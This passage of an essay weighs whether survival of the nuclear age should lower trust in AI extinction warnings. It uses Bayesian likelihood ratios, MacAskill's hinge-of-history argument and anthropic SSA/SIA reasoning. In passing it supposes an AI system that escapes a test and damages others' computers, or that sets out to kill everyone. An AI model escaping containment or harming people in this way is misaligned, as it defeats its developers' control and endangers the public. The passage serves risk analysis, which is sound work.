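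The most useful comparison with nuclear alarm is an earlier fear of air power. In a 1932 British parliamentary debate on disarmament, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power doing more of the damage than any other force. War came in 1939, and bombers struck London, Dresden and Tokyo, but European civilisation survived. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed around seven per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier.

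Nobody has been able to check nuclear alarm in this way. The 81 years since Hiroshima count against high estimates of how likely nuclear war was, but they cannot show how destructive one would have been. In the 1946 sentence that Miron quotes, the Emergency Committee was predicting how destructive a war would be if one broke out. No such war has broken out, so the prediction remains untested.

Baldwin's error shows that intelligent, well-informed people can greatly overestimate how much damage a new weapon will do, and Russell's odds of extinction depended on such an estimate. But this one case is limited evidence about Russell's estimate, because a hydrogen bomb is many thousands of times more powerful than any bomb that fell on London.

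### A warning of 1 per cent a year

The failed-predictions argument treats warnings as either true or false, but a warning about a modest risk doesn't fit either category. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, there is a 74 per cent chance that thirty years will pass without the disaster. If Landau-Taylor is right that people stop listening when a predicted apocalypse hasn't happened within twenty or thirty years, the public would dismiss an accurate warning of this kind about three times in four. Similarly, the 64 years since the Cuban missile crisis don't show that a warning like Hellman's was a false alarm.

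Warnings about AI, like those about nuclear weapons, differ widely in how likely they hold catastrophe to be. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of doom that range from Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent to 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. If humanity survives the thirty years that Hinton's figures cover, its survival will favour zero risk over his 20 per cent estimate by only 1.25 to 1. If Yampolskiy's figure were for the same thirty years, survival would favour zero risk over it by 10,000 to 1. Treating these estimates as a single "AI doom prediction" is as misleading as treating Snow's certainty and Russell's even odds as the same forecast.

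### People who thought their own time decisive

MacAskill's argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) is about moments in history rather than technologies. He considers the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending resources now instead of investing them for later. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is about one in a hundred million.

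MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the decisive moment of all history is fishy as well as unlikely, like dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. A perfect order should make you suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, since the order would then be far less surprising. Similarly, if your reasoning tells you that you live at the decisive moment, a mistake in the reasoning is a better explanation than the conclusion being true.

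MacAskill also gives examples of people who thought their own time was decisive. Li Si, an adviser to the Qin ruler who unified China, urged the ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In his 2019 post, MacAskill lists other periods that would have seemed decisive to people at the time, including the beginnings of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. He supposes that if our time is not special, there was still about a 1 in 100 chance that it would seem so. Seeming special then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 to 1, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

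MacAskill's list of times that may really have been unusually influential includes the Cold War, so nuclear alarmists may not belong with Li Si, despite appearances. The Cold War could have been decisive even though humanity survived it.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, shows why the argument has little force against warnings of extinction. MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that humanity has a vast future, so it would be false if AI killed everyone next year. Someone can therefore give the hypothesis a tiny probability and still think that extinction is very likely.

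Mogensen also objects to the size of the prior. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, there is a 10 per cent chance that the million most influential people are 1 in 7,700 of everyone from now on. That possibility alone adds about 1 in 77,000 to the prior, at least thirteen orders of magnitude more than the one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets by assuming a trillion trillion future people. So the prior depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which is what the warnings are about.

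MacAskill has changed his mind and now thinks that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him again, it titled one part of the conversation "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

### What could carry over to AI

The nuclear case could bear on AI as evidence of how reliable the people who give warnings are, how competently humanity handles dangerous technology, or how great the hazard is.

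Humanity's survival can lower an estimate of AI risk by making people who warn of extinction look less reliable. In an example with made-up numbers, careful forecasters give the true probability of disaster and alarmists give ten times the true probability. Someone who thinks that people who issue such warnings are, as a group, equally likely to be careful or alarmist should respond to a 10 per cent warning about AI by putting the risk at 5.5 per cent. Russell's 1958 forecast of even odds of extinction is evidence about which they are. Humanity had a 50 per cent chance of reaching 1998 if he was careful, and a 95 per cent chance if he was an alarmist. Survival therefore favours "alarmist" by 1.9 to 1, which lowers the estimate for AI from 5.5 to 4.1 per cent.

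Snow's forecast lowers the estimate for AI much further. If his 99 per cent is treated in the same way, and his conditions held, ten years without an explosion favour "alarmist" by 90 to 1 and the estimate falls to 1.1 per cent. So the nuclear case can count heavily against AI warnings from people who reason as Snow did, but only a little against warnings from those who reason as Russell did in 1958. Even this assumes that people warning about AI now share a habit of exaggeration with a different group sixty years ago, which is the assumption most favourable to the sceptic.

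In an online discussion of whether humanity's nuclear record is a good or bad sign about its competence, one commenter explained the record by counting people instead of worlds. The original poster replied that people who doubt humanity's competence should still lose some credibility, since a nuclear war would quite likely have left survivors.

Another commenter gave an example in which a competent humanity has a 70 per cent chance that everyone survives the nuclear age, a 20 per cent chance that a war leaves 5 per cent of people alive, and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. For a less competent humanity, the chance that everyone survives is 10 per cent, the chance that everyone dies is 70 per cent, and the middle figure is the same. Someone who starts undecided and uses SSA, counting only people alive now as observers, becomes just 52 per cent confident that humanity is competent.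 Under SIA the figure is 87.5 per cent, the same as from comparing the 70 and 10 per cent chances directly. If the observer class includes everyone who has ever lived, the SSA result moves close to the SIA one, so the absence of nuclear war is probably real evidence of competence.

Humanity's survival of the nuclear era is evidence of a fairly specific skill, restraint. A handful of governments held weapons that they mostly hoped never to use, whereas companies build AI systems to be used as widely as possible. Good judgement in a crisis would help with both technologies, but a long record of not using nuclear weapons is weak evidence about how safely people will operate AI systems every day.

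The nuclear record is least useful for judging how dangerous AI is, because nothing about missiles settles whether AI systems can be made to do what people want. *Memetic Judo #1* makes an inductive argument for greater danger, which it credits to the AI researcher Connor Leahy. The largest amount of damage that available technology can do, its "blast radius", has grown from clubs to gunpowder to nuclear arsenals, and if that continues it will one day include the whole Earth. Landau-Taylor accepts the trend but replies that it can't be used to predict whether a catastrophe will come in five years, fifty or five hundred.

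According to Axios, LeCun says that any estimate of AI doom is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His comparison is reassuring only if a nuclear holocaust is itself unlikely, and he treats nuclear war as a real danger rather than a discredited one.

### Evidence from AI itself

Warnings about AI cover events with very different values of Q, humanity's chance of surviving them. If an AI system set out to kill everyone and was able to do it, Q would be close to zero. No one would be left to learn from the first case, so people who fear this outcome say humanity has to prevent it without practice.

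The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against warnings of one, because most people who give these warnings expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. People would therefore expect to be alive in October 2026 whether future AI turns out to be deadly or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It would also be close to 1 for a Martian, whose existence doesn't depend on human survival, so the weakness of the evidence doesn't imply an anthropic shadow.

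Humanity is almost certain to survive smaller AI accidents (their Q is practically 1), so people can count and study them. For example, if an AI system escapes from a test and damages other people's computers, investigators can gather direct evidence of how well its developer can contain it. Arguments about observers don't change the strength of that evidence. But as with the nuclear close calls, we don't know how likely such accidents were to turn into something much worse.

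Sceptics can accept everything said here about selection and still reasonably reply that selection effects may remove a reason to distrust people who warn of extinction, but don't give a reason to believe them. Landau-Taylor complains that AI warnings jump from the claim that catastrophe is possible to the claim that it is near, and he asks for an argument that covers every step. The probabilities attached to the warnings don't provide that argument. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

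MacAskill similarly complained in his chapter that the arguments were informal and did not rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. He doubted that they deserved much more weight than one well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance, which has a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1. He was writing before ChatGPT, and there is more to observe now, but the demand for evidence is fair.

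The amount of evidence needed depends on the prior. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, would raise a prior of 1 per cent to about 21 per cent, but a prior of one in a hundred million only to about one in four million. Landau-Taylor's demand for a complete argument makes sense for someone whose prior is near one in a hundred million, or for someone deciding whether doom is likely. It is too strict for giving the danger a 10 per cent chance, since a person who starts at 1 per cent needs a combined ratio of only 11 to 1 to get there.
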